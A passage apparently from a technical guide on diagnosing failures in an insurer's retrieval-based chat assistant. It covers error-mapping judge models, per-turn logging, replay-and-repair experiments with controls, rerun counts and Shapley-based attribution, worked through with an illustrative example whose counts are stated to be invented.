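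A judge model then uses the map to diagnose a run. It lists the errors it can find, then makes a second pass to look for others that are likely to follow from them, according to the map. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score for naming the right kinds of error, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms, rose from 33.5 to 42.1 out of 100 on one set of runs. However, accuracy in locating the errors fell from 35.7% to 30.2%. Some other models got better at locating errors, but the map helps more with identifying the kinds of error because it is based on which errors occur together.

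The map could help the insurer group its failures. It might show that outdated passages lead to wrong excesses, which lead to wrong payouts, in which case fixing the index would remove all three. EDGE's repair test is less suitable for retrieval because it keeps all tool outputs fixed. If a corrected excess changed the next search query, the test would still return the old passages.

EDGE was developed for systems in which several agents share a task, so some of its error types, such as failed handovers, do not occur in the insurer's conversation. The repair method transfers well, though the repaired runs need the same scripted questions as the original. A conversation is easier to diagnose in one respect, because each question has its own right answer and the tester can check turn 4 directly.

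### What to log at each turn

The tester can only repair and rerun a turn if the log records what the assistant received.

| What to log | Example from turn 4 | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Query and filters as sent | "excess for a lost-baggage claim", Standard plan | A bad rewrite or a missing filter |
| Document identifiers and versions | Baggage policy, version 3, section 4 | The replaced policy |
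| Dates | Terms ended in March, search ran in October | Expired evidence |
| Status and error text | Success, five passages | An outage or an empty result |
| Full prompt, including the history | The passage with the £50 excess | Text that the application cut, or an error it hid |
| Model, settings and tool descriptions | The exact model version | Whether a rerun uses the same set-up |
| Reply | "The excess is £50" | A figure that later turns may reuse |

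*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a replay system built on similar records. The system returns the recorded results up to the chosen step instead of making new calls, and it stops if a request differs from the original. It reproduced the original failure in 80.8% of reruns, compared with 68.0% when the agents restarted from the beginning.

Outside services can still change between the original run and the replay. In one reported case, Wikipedia returned a page during the original run but refused the request during the replay because it exceeded a rate limit. The insurer should therefore keep a copy of the index as it was on the day of the conversation.

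### Repairing the insurer's conversation turn by turn

The log shows two faulty searches, at turns 4 and 5. At turn 6, the search returned a current passage about how the insurer pays claims, but no passage with the excess. The tester can then proceed as follows:

1. Replay the conversation without a repair, and check that the prompts match the log and that the assistant usually answers £850.
2. Go back to just before the chosen turn, run the logged query on the current policy documents, and give the assistant the result.
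3. Let the assistant write new replies up to turn 6. Any other faulty search still uses the old documents.
4. Repeat this several times, and run an equal number of controls that restart at the same turn with the original search result.

The first step needs a comparison with the original run, because replays can match each other without matching it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored saved states of a test environment whose tools failed at random. Five copies of each state behaved identically in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when the failure rate was 5% and in 20 cases when it was 20%. They differed because the saved state left out the position of the random-number generator. If the insurer's injector draws faults at random, the log should include this position too.

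The controls in step 4 show how often the assistant gets the payout right without a repair. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use such a control to score repairs. With $k$ reruns of each kind, the effect of repairing turn $t$ is

$$\hat\rho(t) = \frac{\text{right answers with the repair}}{k} - \frac{\text{right answers without it}}{k}.$$

The control is necessary because restarting alone sometimes helps. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random steps and repeated the agent's original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

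The insurer's results might look like this, with 20 reruns of each kind. These counts are invented.

| Repair | £825 with the repair | £825 without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 4: current policy instead of the old one | 17 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 70 points |
| Turn 5: current policy instead of the old one | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 points |
| Turn 6: add the passage with the £75 excess | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 60 points |

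Repairing turn 4 changes the payout, but repairing turn 5 does not, even though the closed office was the easier mistake to see. Repairing turn 6 also changes the payout, because the assistant can still use the right excess if it receives it then. A successful repair therefore shows where a fix would help, which may be later than the original error. Canale and Soulis make the same point about an agent that skips a policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, where correcting either step can make the run succeed. To find the original error, the tester should take the earliest turn that has a fault in the log and changes the answer when repaired.

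#### How many reruns are enough

With hosted models, reruns vary even at a temperature of zero because providers process requests in batches that change with demand, according to research that *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites. The smaller the effect, the more reruns the tester needs. If the assistant is right in four of five repaired runs and one of five controls, Fisher's exact test gives $p \approx 0.21$, so the difference could be chance. The same rates with ten runs of each kind give $p \approx 0.02$. Reliably detecting a smaller effect, such as 60% against 30%, takes about 40 runs of each kind.

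Starting with a few reruns takes less computation. Shen and colleagues ran eight continuations from each of a set of spaced points, then up to 32 on either side of the largest drop. Even so, they needed an average of 331 continuations per failed run, because the runs were long and they had no log of known faults to narrow the search. The three repairs and their controls in the insurer's table require 240 new replies, but starting with eight reruns of each kind would take only 96.

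### When no single repair gives a clear answer

Two faults can each be enough to cause the wrong payout. Suppose the customer had asked at turn 5 whether the excess applies to each bag, and the assistant had repeated the £50. The wrong figure could then reach turn 6 from either turn 4 or turn 5, so either repair alone might appear to have no effect. Whenever the log shows two faults, the tester should also repair both turns together.

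If repairing both turns corrects the answer but repairing either one alone does not, the two turns share the responsibility. Shah divides it using Shapley values, which average the effect of each repair over every order in which the repairs could be made. Here, whichever repair comes second corrects the answer, so each turn gets half. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of faults, so this method is practical only when there are few suspected faults.

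Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif studied customer-service conversations in which the agent often gave up while the goal was still achievable. A replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures.

Luck can also make a repair look successful. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. In another case, a rerun produced the accepted answer of 30% for how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve without finding the weather records, and its output described the answer as based on general patterns. *VERSE* (2026) counts a repair only if it also works in a second replay. The insurer's tester should also check that the £75 passage was in the prompt whenever the assistant answered £825.

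An agent may also recover by luck in the original conversation, for example by looking up the excess again at turn 6. The payout is then right, so nobody investigates, and the replaced policy stays in the index. Checking the log for old document versions after every conversation would find the policy without any reruns.
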